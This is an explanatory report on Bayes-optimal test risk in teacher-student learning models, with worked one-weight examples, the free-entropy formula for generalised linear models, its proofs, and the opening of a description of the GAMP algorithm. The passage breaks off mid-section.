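# Bayes-optimal test risk on finite data, and the hard phase that first-order methods do not pass

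## What is the lowest test error that a finite training set allows?

The Bayes-optimal test risk is the lowest average error on new data that any method can reach from a training set of a given size, with no limit on computing time. It depends on the source of the data and the number of examples. It can be calculated exactly only when the probabilities of the source can be written down in full, so researchers mostly study artificial problems, in which the inputs are random and the labels come from a hidden rule. For many such problems, theorists have an explicit formula for the risk that holds when there are many examples and many unknown parameters. The formulas also showed that some problems have a range of sample sizes, called the hard phase, where the training set contains enough information for a good prediction but the best known fast algorithms predict less accurately than the data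 allow.

In 1989, the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida studied an early problem of this kind for the perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Insights on Gradient-Based Algorithms in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimisation*, Zdeborová (2022) illustrated the practical motive with CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 samples. Zdeborová asked how many samples a learner really needs and, if the minimum is far lower, whether architectures or algorithms are responsible for the difference. Researchers can answer this for data from a distribution they define, but not for photographs, because nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from.

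### A data source with a hidden rule

A training set D consists of n examples. Each example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with a label y, which may be a number or a category. A predictor is any function that maps an input to a guess at its label, and a loss function measures how wrong the guess is. Squared loss is (y − guess)². 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the fraction of mistakes. The test risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh pair (x, y) from the same source as the training set. Error on the training examples is a poor guide to test risk, since a look-up table gets every training example right.

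The standard artificial source of data is the teacher-student model, which *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) sets out step by step. One draws a weight vector w at random from a distribution called the prior, then draws n inputs x and, for each, a label whose probability depends on x and w. This probability is the likelihood. For a noiseless perceptron, the label is just the sign of x·w. The learner, called the student, receives the n pairs and the formulas for the prior and the likelihood, but not w, and tries to match the hidden rule, called the teacher.

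What the learner can conclude about w is the posterior, the probability distribution over possible teachers once the training data are in. Bayes' formula gives it:

P(w | D) = P(w) × P(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, w) / Z(D)

The constant Z(D) makes the probabilities add up to one. There is only one true w, and the spread of the posterior reflects the learner's uncertainty about it.

Knowing in this detail how the data were generated can change an estimate considerably. Zdeborová and Krzakala borrow an example in which unstable particles leave a source and decay at exponentially distributed distances from it, but the detector registers only decays between 1 and 20 centimetres away. Six decays appear at 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 centimetres. Their average is 4.6 centimetres, but with a flat prior the most probable value of the typical decay length is about 3.7 centimetres, because the likelihood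 accounts for the shorter flights that the detector misses.

### The best predictor

Fix the training set D and let f be any predictor at all. Its expected test loss, given what D reveals about the teacher, is an average over w from the posterior, over a fresh input x, and over the label y that this w would produce. The Bayes-optimal risk is the smallest value that this average can take:

R*(D) = minimum over f of E[ loss(y, f(x)) | D ]

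Since f may answer each input separately, one can minimise input by input. For squared loss, write m for the posterior average of the label at x, that is, the mean of y given x and D. The expected loss of a guess a splits into two parts:

E[(y − a)² | x, D] = E[(y − m)² | x, D] + (m − a)²

The cross term 2(m − a)·E[y − m | x, D] is zero by the definition of m. Of the other two terms, E[(y − m)² | x, D] does not depend on a, and (m − a)² is zero only at a = m. So the posterior mean is the best guess, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance of the label. For 0-1 loss, the guess a is wrong with probability 1 − P(a | x, D), which is smallest for the most probable label. If the posterior gives one label 70 per cent and the other 30, the best possible predictor is still wrong 30 per cent of the time on that input.

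Here f can be any predictor, not just a neural network, and it doesn't matter how hard it is to compute m, which is an integral over d unknown weights. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, also prove that adding randomness to a predictor never helps, and that the risk, averaged over training sets, never rises as n grows. Intuitively, the risk can't rise because a predictor with n + 1 examples can ignore one of them.

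### An example with one unknown number

The teacher is a single number w drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Labels are y = xw + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 0.25. Test inputs are also drawn from N(0,1), and the loss is squared error.

With a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior is also normal. Its precision, the inverse of its variance, is 1 from the prior plus x²/0.25 from each training example. If the three training inputs are 1, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 2.25, so the examples contribute 2.25/0.25 = 9 and the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. At a test input x, the label's variance given the training data is 0.25 + 0.1x². The average of x² is 1, so the Bayes-optimal risk is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.

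Suppose instead that the inputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 0.75, so the precision is 1 + 3 = 4, the posterior variance is 0.25 and the risk is 0.50. Both training sets have three examples, but we learn less about w from this one because its smaller inputs make the signal xw smaller relative to the noise. With no examples, the risk would be 1.25.

A learner who knew w would predict xw, and its only error would come from the noise. Its risk would be 0.25 in either case, which is the lowest possible and is called the Bayes risk.

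The prediction depends on the labels. For inputs 1, 1, 0.5 and labels 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, the posterior mean of w is (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.3)/0.25, divided by the precision 10, which is 0.92. Ordinary least squares, which picks the w that minimises the squared error on the training set, gives 1.02. The optimal estimate is slightly lower because the prior pulls it towards zero. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on w² to the training loss, also gives 0.92 if the penalty is 0.25w². So an ordinary training method is Bayes-optimal in this problem if the penalty is set correctly.

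### Risks with similar names

Papers use the term "Bayes risk" for different quantities. Xu and Raginsky use it for the best error attainable from the data, 0.35 above, and call the 0.25 its fundamental limit. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) gives every learning rule, optimal or not, its own Bayes risk, and calls the value with the teacher known the "oracle" Bayes risk. This report uses the terms from *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, a study of a solvable attention model by Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025). There, "Bayes risk" is the error with the teacher known, and "Bayes-optimal risk" is the best test risk from a finite batch of data.

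Xu and Raginsky call the difference between the two, 0.10 in the example, the minimum excess risk. It measures the extra error due to not knowing the teacher, and more data reduce it but do not change the Bayes risk. A small excess need not mean a small error. If the label is a function of x and w multiplied by mean-zero noise, the best guess under squared loss is always zero, whether or not w is known. The excess is then zero, but the error can be arbitrarily large. For smooth models with a fixed number d of parameters, Xu and Raginsky derive upper bounds on the excess of order d/n under logarithmic loss, the loss for predictors that output probabilities. Such a bound shrinks as n grows, but its dependence on d suggests that the excess may persist if d grows along with n.

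A trained model's test risk can be lower than the Bayes-optimal risk. If the true w is 1.2, the least-squares fit of 1.02 from above has a test risk of 0.25 + (1.2 − 1.02)², about 0.28, which is below the Bayes-optimal 0.35. If the true w is 0.6, its risk is about 0.43. The Bayes-optimal risk is the lowest possible average over all teachers compatible with the data, weighted by the posterior, because the learner cannot tell which of them is the real one. Averaged this way, the least-squares fit has a risk of 0.36.

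Averaged over training sets whose three inputs are drawn from N(0,1), the Bayes-optimal risk is about 0.39 and the least-squares risk is 0.50, because occasionally all three inputs are close to zero and the least-squares fit is very poor. The difference between this average and the error for one training set also matters in cross-validation, which estimates test error by leaving out one part of the data at a time, fitting on the rest and scoring the part left out. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least squares in a linear model with normal noise, the resulting estimate is, for given inputs, statistically independent of the fitted model's error. It estimates the fitting method's average error over many training sets. The error bars are also unreliable. In their simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss 10 per cent of the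 time missed 31 per cent of the time. In small experiments, a gap to the theoretical optimum computed from a cross-validation score may therefore be misleading. In the high-dimensional problems where the theory is exact, the distinction mostly disappears because the risk hardly varies from one training set to the next.

The lowest test error for a single teacher is not a useful quantity, because some predictor reaches it without using the data. If w is 1.2, for example, the predictor that always answers 1.2x has risk 0.25. A meaningful optimum has to measure performance across many teachers, and there are two common ways to do this. The Bayesian approach averages the risk over teachers, weighted by the prior. The minimax approach seeks the method with the lowest worst-case risk over a family of teachers. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) contrasts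 minimax bounds, which concern whether an algorithm can work well for all distributions in a family, with the Bayesian setting and its prior.

In the example, with inputs 1, 1 and 0.5, least squares has an average risk of 0.361 for every w, and no method has a smaller worst-case risk. The posterior mean has risk 0.34 + 0.01w², so it does better for teachers near zero and worse when |w| is above about 1.45. Under the prior, roughly one teacher in seven is in that range. The right comparison depends on whether extreme teachers are rare, which has to come from the prior.

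| Quantity | What it measures | Name in Duranthon and colleagues | Example, inputs 1, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | Error that remains with the teacher known | Bayes risk (in population) | 0.25 |
| Bayes-optimal risk | Lowest expected error of any predictor, given D | Bayes-optimal risk (empirical) | 0.35 |
| Risk of one trained model | Error of this fit for this teacher | Test risk | 0.28 for least squares if w = 1.2 and the labels are as above |
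| Risk averaged over training sets | Mean error of a fitting method over teachers and labels | None | 0.36 for least squares |
| Minimax risk | Smallest worst-case error over teachers | None | 0.36 |
| Minimal population risk | Lowest error of one model type, with unlimited data | Minimal population risk | 0.25 for predictions of the form ax |

The last row is there because people easily confuse it with the Bayes risk. The two are equal when the model type contains the best predictor for the true teacher. A model that can only output a constant cannot get a risk below 0.25 + w², however many examples it has.

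### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

In the linear example, averaging the predictions xw over the posterior gives the same result as predicting once with the average w. For a non-linear rule, the results usually differ. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the optimal predictor, which averages the outputs of all plausible teachers, from the plug-in predictor, which averages the weights first and then applies the rule once. The plug-in predictor is worse under squared loss.

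An extreme case shows why. Suppose the label is |xw|, with no noise and the same prior N(0,1), and the single training example is x = 1, y = 1. The teacher weight w is then either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Both values predict |x| for every new input, so the averaged prediction is exactly right. The average weight is 0, so the plug-in predictor outputs 0 for every input and has a test risk of 1.

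Milder versions of this occur wherever the posterior is broad. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and, at some input, teachers holding 70 per cent of the posterior probability answer 1. Under squared loss, the averaged prediction of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for predicting 1. Under 0-1 loss, predicting 1 is optimal. For the perceptron with 0-1 loss, Barbier and colleagues note that the plug-in predictor coincides with the optimal one. In high dimension the weighted sum x·w, with w drawn from the posterior, is close to normal and hence symmetric about its mean, so the sign of the mean is also the majority vote.

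A method that must output one set of weights is at a disadvantage because the average of many non-linear predictors is generally not a predictor of the same form. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* treats this as a separate performance gap. In the teacher-student perceptron, *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives a closed formula for the error of an ensemble of students trained on the same data, and this error is always lower than that of a typical single student.

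For squared loss in the linear example, predicting with a single teacher drawn at random from the posterior, instead of the posterior mean, exactly doubles the excess over the Bayes risk. The true w and the random pick are independent draws from the posterior, so their expected squared distance is twice the posterior variance. The excess rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the risk is 0.45. *Exact theory of next-token prediction* (2026) finds the same factor of two in a solvable model with a noisy linear teacher.

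This calculation relies on a general fact that physicists call the Nishimori condition. If the learner's prior and likelihood are the true ones, then on average over data sets the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a random draw from the posterior. Zdeborová and Krzakala derive this from Bayes' formula by showing that, given the data, the teacher and the draw are independent and have the same distribution. A learner can therefore calculate the expected error of the optimal prediction from the spread of the posterior, without knowing the teacher.

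### When the prior or the noise is wrong

All of this assumes that the learner's formulas match the source. If there is a mismatch, as Zdeborová and Krzakala call it, predictions get worse. Under squared loss, the split in the derivation above shows that the error increases by exactly the mean squared distance between the learner's predictions and the optimal ones. The Nishimori condition also fails, so the learner's calculation of its own error is no longer reliable.

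The one-parameter example shows that one of these two losses can occur without the other. The inputs are still 1, 1 and 0.5 and the source is unchanged, so only the learner's assumptions differ.

| The learner assumes | Actual average risk | Risk the learner computes |
|---|---|---|
| The truth (prior variance 1, noise variance 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prior variance 100 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Prior variance 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.26 |
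| Noise variance 1 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Noise variance 0.025 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A prior that is much too wide barely raises the test error, because three informative examples outweigh it. A prior that is much too narrow makes the learner nearly ignore the data. Its test error is then close to 1.25, the error with no data, but the risk it computes is close to the theoretical floor. Understating the noise tenfold barely hurts the predictions but makes the learner about ten times too confident.

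If the teacher is quadratic and every candidate in the learner's posterior is linear, the learner has the wrong form of rule, and more data will not remove the resulting error. Xu and Raginsky observe that Bayesian learning has no such approximation error unless the model family or the prior is misspecified.

In the teacher-student model, whoever builds the source chooses the prior and tells the learner, so the long-standing disagreement among statisticians about where a prior should come from does not arise. Zdeborová and Krzakala say they do not consider the Bayesian approach more correct than others, and adopt it because the link with physics is clearest there. Barbier and colleagues assume in the 2017 paper that the learner knows the prior and the output rule, and remark that the task can only be harder without this knowledge. A lower bound on the informed learner's error therefore also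 applies to learners who know less, as long as the comparison averages over teachers drawn from that prior.

Whether such a bound applies to real tasks is more debatable. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) use a neural network with random weights as the teacher. They concede that this may look artificial, but argue that results about learning networks should carry over widely because networks can approximate very general functions. This argument has a gap, because a function that some setting of the weights approximates need not be typical of random weights, and the Bayes-optimal risk is an average over typical teachers. Even if the results don't carry over, the bound still limits every model trained on the same artificial data, which makes it a clean test of training algorithms.

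In the one-parameter example, more examples would soon outweigh any reasonable prior. But with n = αd examples for d weights, the prior continues to matter because there are only α examples per weight, however large d becomes. The noise level, by contrast, is a single number that every example helps determine, so with many examples its posterior concentrates on the true value. A learner who isn't given the noise level can therefore estimate it from the training set with almost no loss.

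## How is this risk computed when examples and parameters are both numerous?

In the example with a single weight, we could compute the Bayes-optimal risk in a few lines of arithmetic. With d unknown weights, the posterior mean of a label is an integral over d variables, and computing it directly soon becomes infeasible as d grows. A grid with ten points per weight has 10^d points, which for 100 weights is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

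Special structure in the prior, such as sparsity, does not necessarily make the posterior easy to compute. *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (Reeves and Pfister, 2019) gives the example of a linear teacher with 10,000 weights, of which about 20 per cent are non-zero. If the learner knew which weights were non-zero, the posterior would be normal and could be computed with ordinary linear algebra. Without that knowledge, the posterior is a mixture with one term for each of the 2^10,000 possible sets of non-zero weights.

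The average error is much easier to compute than any single prediction. In the proportional limit, where n and d both grow without bound while α = n/d stays fixed, the Bayes-optimal risk converges to a number that depends only on α, the prior and the rule for the labels. To compute it, one first expresses the risk in terms of a single quantity, the overlap q, and then finds q.

### One overlap in place of d weights

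The 2017 paper by Barbier and colleagues covers generalised linear models, in which the label depends on the input only through one weighted sum:

y = φ(z, a), with z = (x₁w₁ + … + x_d w_d)/√d

Here a is random noise and φ is a function that the learner knows. Taking φ = z + a gives linear regression, and φ = sign(z) gives the perceptron. Two other cases are φ = |z|, which discards the sign of z, and φ = max(0, z), the ReLU function common in neural networks. The entries of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are independent draws from the prior, scaled so that their mean square is 1. Dividing by √d keeps z of order one as d grows.

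Let ŵ be the posterior mean of the weights, and let ẑ = x·ŵ/√d be the learner's estimate of z for a fresh input. Both z and ẑ are sums of d small independent terms, so they are jointly normal for large d by the central limit theorem. Their joint distribution then depends on three numbers: the variance of z, which is 1, the variance of ẑ, |ŵ|²/d, and their covariance, w·ŵ/d.

The variance of ẑ and its covariance with z are in fact the same number. The reason is the Nishimori identity, the exact form of the fact from the previous section that the teacher looks like a random draw from the posterior. Let w¹, w², …, wᵏ be independent draws from the posterior given the training set D. Then for any bounded function g,

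E[g(D, w¹, w², …, wᵏ)] = E[g(D, w, w², …, wᵏ)]

so that the true w can replace any one of the draws. *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) has a proof of a few lines: drawing the teacher and then the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the teacher from the posterior. The name comes from the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori, who, as *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) recounts, found such identities in the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions.

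Applying the identity to the product w¹·w²/d shows that the average of |ŵ|²/d equals the average of w·ŵ/d. This common value is the overlap q, which is 0 if the learner has learned nothing from the data and 1 if it has found the teacher. The estimation error per weight, |w − ŵ|²/d, is 1 − 2q + q = 1 − q. By the same identity, two independent posterior samples have the same average overlap with each other as either has with the teacher.

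From the learner's side, a fresh z therefore has the form

z = √q V + √(1 − q) W

where V and W are independent standard normal variables, and the learner knows V but not W. The whole training set enters through q. Under squared loss, the best prediction averages the label over W and the noise, and its error is

E[φ(V, a)²] − E_V[ (E_{W,a} φ(√q V + √(1 − q) W, a))² ]

This risk is the mean square of the label minus the mean square of the best prediction. V can replace z in the first average because both are standard normal. If the label is z plus noise of variance Δ, the risk is 1 − q + Δ.

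For the perceptron under 0-1 loss, the best guess is the sign of V, which is wrong with probability arccos(√q)/π. This error is 50 per cent at q = 0, 25 per cent at q = 0.5 and about 10 per cent at q = 0.9. A single teacher drawn from the posterior has a higher error, arccos(q)/π, which is 33 per cent at q = 0.5.

When the label is |z|, the weights w and −w produce identical labels, so the posterior mean of the weights is exactly zero whatever the sample size. The estimation error per weight therefore stays at 1, even when the learner knows the teacher up to its sign and predicts well. Barbier and colleagues instead measure the error on the products wᵢwⱼ, which do not change when every weight flips sign. This error tends to 1 − q², where q is now the absolute overlap of a posterior sample with the teacher.

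### The free-entropy formula

Finding q for each α relies on Z(D), the normalising constant in Bayes' formula, which is the prior probability of the training labels under the learner's model. For a noiseless perceptron, Z(D) is the share of the prior's weight vectors that classify every training example correctly. The first example always halves this share. Later examples cut it by less on average, because the surviving vectors increasingly agree. Reeves and Pfister prove more generally that each new observation adds less information on average than the one before, whenever the labels are independent given the teacher. Z(D) shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, so theorists work with the free entropy, (1/d) ln Z(D), which stays finite.

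Barbier and colleagues prove that the free entropy converges to the maximum over q between 0 and 1 of the minimum over r ≥ 0 of

F(q, r) = ψ_prior(r) + α ψ_label(q) − rq/2

The function ψ_prior(r) comes from a problem with a single weight w₀, drawn from the prior. The learner sees √r w₀ plus standard normal noise, so r is a signal-to-noise ratio. ψ_prior(r) is the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, leaving out factors that do not involve the weight. The prior enters the formula only through this function.

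The function ψ_label(q) comes from a problem with a single label, in which the learner knows V, as above, and must predict a label produced by z = √q V + √(1 − q) W. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the label that occurs. It is multiplied by α because there are α labels per weight, and it is the only term that depends on the labeling rule.

The coupling −rq/2 ties the two small problems together. At the solution, the slopes of F in both directions are zero, which gives

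q = 2ψ′_prior(r) and r = 2α ψ′_label(q)

As the signal-to-noise ratio of a Gaussian channel increases, the output gains information about the input at a rate equal to half the smallest achievable mean squared error. So 2ψ′_prior(r) is 1 minus the error of the best estimate of w₀. Although the data couple the d weights, the large problem behaves like d separate one-weight problems, and q is the overlap a learner would get by estimating each weight from its own noisy observation with signal-to-noise ratio r. The equation for r gives this ratio, which depends on the number of labels per weight and on how accurately the learner already knows the weights as a whole.

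The same function also gives the risk under logarithmic loss. One more example raises α by 1/d. Since F is stationary in q and r, this changes ln Z(D) by ψ_label(q) on average. The change in ln Z(D) is the log-probability that the learner gave to the new label, so −ψ_label(q) at the optimal q is the Bayes-optimal risk for a learner that outputs probabilities.

Several pairs (q, r) can satisfy both equations. When they do, the pair with the largest F gives the Bayes-optimal error. The hard phase, covered in a later section, arises from such cases.

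### Linear regression worked through

Suppose that y = z + noise of variance Δ and that the prior on each weight is normal with variance 1. Both small problems then have closed forms. One finds ψ_prior(r) = r/2 − ½ ln(1 + r), and ψ_label(q) = −½ ln(Δ + 1 − q) plus a constant. The minimum over r is at r = q/(1 − q), which leaves a function of q alone:

F(q) = q/2 + ½ ln(1 − q) − (α/2) ln(Δ + 1 − q) + constant

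The label term rises with q, because a learner closer to the teacher predicts the labels better. The term ½ ln(1 − q) falls without limit as q approaches 1, because very few weight vectors lie that close to the teacher. With Δ = 0.25 and α = 1, F has a single peak at about q = 0.61. Without the constant, F is −0.11 at q = 0, 0.047 at q = 0.5, 0.057 at q = 0.61 and −0.18 at q = 0.9.

Write m = 1 − q for the estimation error per weight. Setting the slope of F to zero and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

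m² + m(Δ + α − 1) − Δ = 0

and its positive root is m = ½[1 − α − Δ + √((α + Δ − 1)² + 4Δ)]. The risk on noisy labels is m + Δ. For Δ = 0.25:

| Examples per weight, α | Overlap q | Estimation error m | Bayes-optimal risk m + Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.390 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.277 |

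In the previous section's terms, the Bayes risk is 0.25 and m is the minimum excess risk. With one example per weight, even the Bayes-optimal learner has more than two and a half times the error it would have if it knew the teacher. For large α the excess risk is close to Δ/α = Δd/n, the same order as the d/n bounds for a fixed number of parameters. At α = 0.5, however, Δ/α is 0.5 while the true excess is 0.64, so the large-sample approximation is of little use when examples are scarce.

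When there is noise, the risk falls smoothly with α, because the quantity under the square root cannot reach zero. Without noise, m is 1 − α up to α = 1 and zero afterwards, since d equations determine d unknowns. The curve then has a corner at α = 1 but no jump.

One can check this calculation without the free entropy. Ridge regression with the right penalty computes the posterior mean here, just as it did with one weight, so the Bayes-optimal risk is the risk of that regression. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) derives this risk from the theory of eigenvalues of large random matrices. Converted to the same units, its formula gives 0.640 at α = 1 and 0.425 at α = 2, matching the table.

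Their result assumes only that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, so ridge regression has the same risk when, for example, each weight is +1 or −1, but it is no longer optimal. Reeves and Pfister show that, for a given variance, a normal prior gives the largest minimum error in the single-weight problem. A learner who knows that the weights are ±1 can achieve a lower risk than the table gives, although calculating how much lower requires numerical integration.

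### From a physicists' conjecture to a theorem

Physicists had versions of this formula for the perceptron by about 1990. They used the replica method, a way of averaging a logarithm. The average of ln Z(D) over random training sets is hard to calculate, but the average of Z(D)ᵏ is easier when k is a whole number. Z(D)ᵏ is an integral over k copies of the weights, called replicas, that share the same training set. After the average over random inputs is taken, the replicas interact only through their overlaps with one another. Physicists then treat k as a continuous variable and use the fact that (Zᵏ − 1)/k tends to ln Z as k tends to 0.

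The 2016 paper *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact*, also by Reeves and Pfister, identifies two gaps in this argument. The calculation takes d to infinity before k to zero, without justifying the swap of limits. It also assumes replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies has the same overlap.

Replica symmetry fails in some problems. The standard example is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of spins in a magnet has a random interaction. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) reviews the formula for this model that Giorgio Parisi conjectured in 1980 and Michel Talagrand proved in 2006. Finding the lowest energy requires minimising over a family of non-decreasing functions, whereas the formula for generalised linear models needs only the two numbers q and r.

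The Nishimori identity makes learning with a known prior and a known rule an easier case. It implies that if the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher hardly fluctuates, neither does the overlap between two posterior samples. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) extends the result from pairs to overlaps among any finite number of samples. The extension adds a little extra information to the problem and applies only when the learner's model is the true one.

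The first proofs were for the linear teacher with normal noise. Reeves and Pfister studied how the information and the error change as observations arrive one at a time, and showed that only one limiting curve is compatible with those changes. Barbier and colleagues proved the general theorem, for generalised linear models, by adaptive interpolation. Barbier and Macris (2017) introduced this method in *The adaptive interpolation method*, applying it to recovering a rank-one matrix from noise, the analogous problem for tensors, and linear regression.

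The calculation uses a family of learning problems indexed by t, from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the learner has the original training set. As t grows, the labels depend less on the original inputs, and to compensate, the learner receives noisy readings of the individual weights. At t = 1 the problem has split into separate problems with one weight or one label each, whose free entropies are exactly ψ_prior and αψ_label. The free entropy of the original problem is therefore the value at t = 1 minus the total change from t = 0 to t = 1.

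The change at each t consists of a simple part, which adds up to the coupling −rq/2, and a remainder. The remainder is the average of a product with one factor Q − q(t), where Q is the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher in the intermediate problem, and q(t) is a function chosen for the proof. Earlier interpolation proofs, by Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli, fixed the path in advance. The adaptive method instead sets q(t) equal to the average of Q at every t, which amounts to solving a differential equation.

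The remainder then vanishes if Q stays close to its average. To guarantee that Q does, the proof gives the learner a small amount of side information about the teacher, which vanishes as d grows, and shows that the variance of Q is then at most of order d^(−1/8). The function r(t) can also be chosen freely. A constant r gives a lower bound on the free entropy, taking r(t) from the slope of ψ_label gives an upper bound, and the two bounds coincide.

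The theorem covers the free entropy, the overlap and the test error for every α at which the maximising q is unique. The exceptions form a countable set, which includes the points where the risk jumps. Computing these quantities requires numerical integration for most priors and label rules. Barbier and colleagues checked that their curves were stable under changes in precision but did not prove bounds on the numerical error.

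Beyond generalised linear models, how much has been proved varies. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025), where the overlap is a small matrix, proves its result under a condition on its own max-min problem. For networks with several wide layers, the 2025 calculation by Barbier and colleagues assumes a replica-symmetric form for the overlaps, even though overlaps can be proved to concentrate quite generally in Bayes-optimal problems. They supported the assumption with simulations in which the Nishimori identity held after long enough sampling. Problems in which each observation involves only a few unknowns are harder too. *The adaptive interpolation method for proving replica formulas* (2019) described adaptive interpolation as still in its infancy for such problems.

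The theorem also does not cover a learner with the wrong prior or noise level. The variance of ẑ and its covariance with z then differ, so a single q no longer describes the problem.

### Other inputs and finite sizes

The proof requires the entries of x to be independent, with mean zero, unit variance and bounded third moments. They need not be normal. Inputs made of random +1s and −1s have the same limiting risk as normal ones, because only the sum z matters and, by the central limit theorem, it becomes normal either way. The prior must have a finite third moment and stay the same as d grows. This excludes a teacher with, say, five non-zero weights however large d becomes, and its z need not be normal. The labels must either be discrete or contain some normal noise, which may be arbitrarily weak. In linear regression without noise, for example, the free entropy can diverge.

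The same approach works for correlated inputs, but the formula changes. For linear regression, Barbier and Macris (2018), in *The Mutual Information in Random Linear Estimation Beyond i.i.d. Matrices*, prove the formula for a large class of data matrices whose distribution does not change under rotation. *Information-theoretic limits and approximate message-passing for high-dimensional time series* (2025) gives a formula for time-series inputs, where successive examples depend on one another. Dobriban and Wager allow any correlation between features as long as the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay bounded.

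In these linear models, the variation in risk between training sets seen in the one-weight example averages out in high dimension. Dobriban and Wager prove that the risk given the training inputs converges to the limit with probability one. *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) has a similar result for time series with a normal prior, where the error given the inputs converges in probability to the limit of the average error.

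Real data are a harder test because images fall into clusters and have strongly dependent features. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) replace the single normal distribution of inputs with a mixture of several and ask when the errors stay the same. They study models that minimise a convex training loss, not the Bayes-optimal predictor, so their results are only indirect evidence about the optimum. Their calculation uses the replica method, and they only sketch a proof.

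For symmetric losses and label rules, the cluster centres do not affect the error if the teacher's weights are uncorrelated with them. If the clusters also share the same covariance, the mixture is equivalent to a single normal distribution. A teacher pointing in a uniformly random direction, such as one drawn from a normal prior, meets the condition on the centres.

Pesce and colleagues then took images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, passed them through a random non-linear map, and labelled them with a random teacher. The training loss followed the prediction for independent normal inputs on all three datasets, but the labels were artificial. In their theory, the equivalence fails if the teacher is even slightly correlated with the cluster centres, or if the clusters have very different covariances. In real classification tasks, the label usually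 is the cluster, or close to it, so the formula for normal inputs will probably fail there without further modelling.

The formulas are often more accurate at finite size than their derivation suggests. The previous section's example has one weight, the fewest possible. With three examples, its risk averaged over normal inputs is about 0.39, and the limit formula at α = 3 gives 0.356. The formula underestimates the excess risk by about a quarter (0.106 instead of 0.140) but the total risk by less than a tenth. Dobriban and Wager simulated ridge regression with correlated features, using 16 features in one experiment and 20 training examples in another, and the average test error over 50,000 test cases followed the limiting curve closely.

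The sparse linear teacher with 10,000 weights is a sharper test. Its exact posterior would need 2^10,000 terms, too many to compute, so Reeves and Pfister estimated the weights with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that takes seconds. They compared the squared error of these estimates with the limit formula, and the two agreed over most sample sizes. In one intermediate range, the algorithm's error was far above the formula's value. The formula is proven for this model, so the gap comes from the algorithm and not from an error in the predicted optimum.

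## Which algorithm is the benchmark, and how is its error predicted?

To find out whether a fast algorithm can reach the Bayes-optimal risk, researchers usually start with generalised approximate message passing (GAMP). *Generalized Approximate Message Passing for Estimation with Random Linear Mixing* (Rangan, 2010) introduced it by extending approximate message passing (AMP) to arbitrary priors and label rules, so it applies to all the generalised linear models of the previous section. In the proportional limit, its error follows a simple recursion, so it can be predicted without running GAMP. No other first-order method, including gradient descent, can achieve a lower error in this limit, as a later section explains.

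GAMP approximates belief propagation, an older algorithm for problems with many interdependent unknowns. Belief propagation uses a network that links each training example to the weights it involves, and passes a probability distribution along every link in both directions until the distributions settle. Montanari notes that the result is exact when the network has no loops. In a generalised linear model, every example involves every weight, so the network has n × d links and many loops. Rangan approximates the distributions by normal ones, which leaves one estimate per weight and one per example.

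### One iteration, line by line

Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs. For example j, let zⱼ be the teacher's weighted sum, which the learner sees only through the label yⱼ. GAMP keeps an estimate ŵ of the weights, a number m that estimates the squared error per weight, and a vector g with one correction per training example. It starts with ŵ at the prior mean, m at the prior variance and g = 0. One iteration is:

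1. ẑ = Xŵ/√d − m g
2. gⱼ = (E[zⱼ | yⱼ, ẑⱼ] − ẑⱼ)/m for each example j
3. r = α × the average of gⱼ² over the examples
4. u = ŵ + Xᵀg/(r√d)
5. ŵᵢ = E[wᵢ | uᵢ] for each weight i, and m = the average of Var[wᵢ | uᵢ]

Line 1 estimates the teacher's weighted sums by taking Xŵ/√d and correcting it with the memory term m g, where g comes from the previous iteration. Physicists call m g the Onsager term.

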